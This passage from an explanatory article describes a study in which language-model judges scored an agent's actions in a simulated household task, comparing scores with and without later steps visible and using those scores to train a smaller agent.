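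### What later steps reveal to a judge

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much it helps a judge to see what happens after an action. Their November study also used only model judges. Six models rated actions in a text-based simulated household. Each saw either the run only up to that action or the whole run, and judged whether the action helped achieve the goal.

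In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug in first, then took it out, heated it and put it back. The table gives the scores from JEV, a commercial model that outputs a number between 0 and 1.

| Action | Seeing the run up to the action | Seeing the immediate result too | Seeing the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
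| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Without the later steps, JEV scored the premature move above going to the microwave, the same mistake as a judge who prefers painting to sanding. Seeing only the immediate result made the mistake worse. With the whole run, JEV gave much more credit to the necessary steps but still scored the premature move higher. Across many successful runs, JEV's average score for the agent's first action at a point where it could have skipped a necessary step rose from 0.41 to 0.59, and the other five models' scores also rose.

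The wording of the question also mattered. When JEV saw the whole run and judged whether each action had helped, it scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was only 0.05 when the question was whether the task would succeed, because that answer is the same for every action in a run.

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model as the agent. JEV completed 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, while the agent it helped to train completed 82.9%. On tasks where one step had to come before another, JEV completed 14.7% and the agent 86.8%. This supports the assumption that judging can be easier than doing, at least for a judge that sees the consequences.

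However, the agent also received a reward for completing the task, and in an earlier study that reward alone had brought the same small model to 72.8%. When JEV was given only the steps up to each action, the agents still reached 78% to 79%, so including later steps accounted for roughly half of the improvement. Every run lasted at most 30 actions and ended with a result that a program could check. A recording of an eight-hour paint job would give a judge far more to review, and it would end before anyone could see whether the paint survives its first winter.
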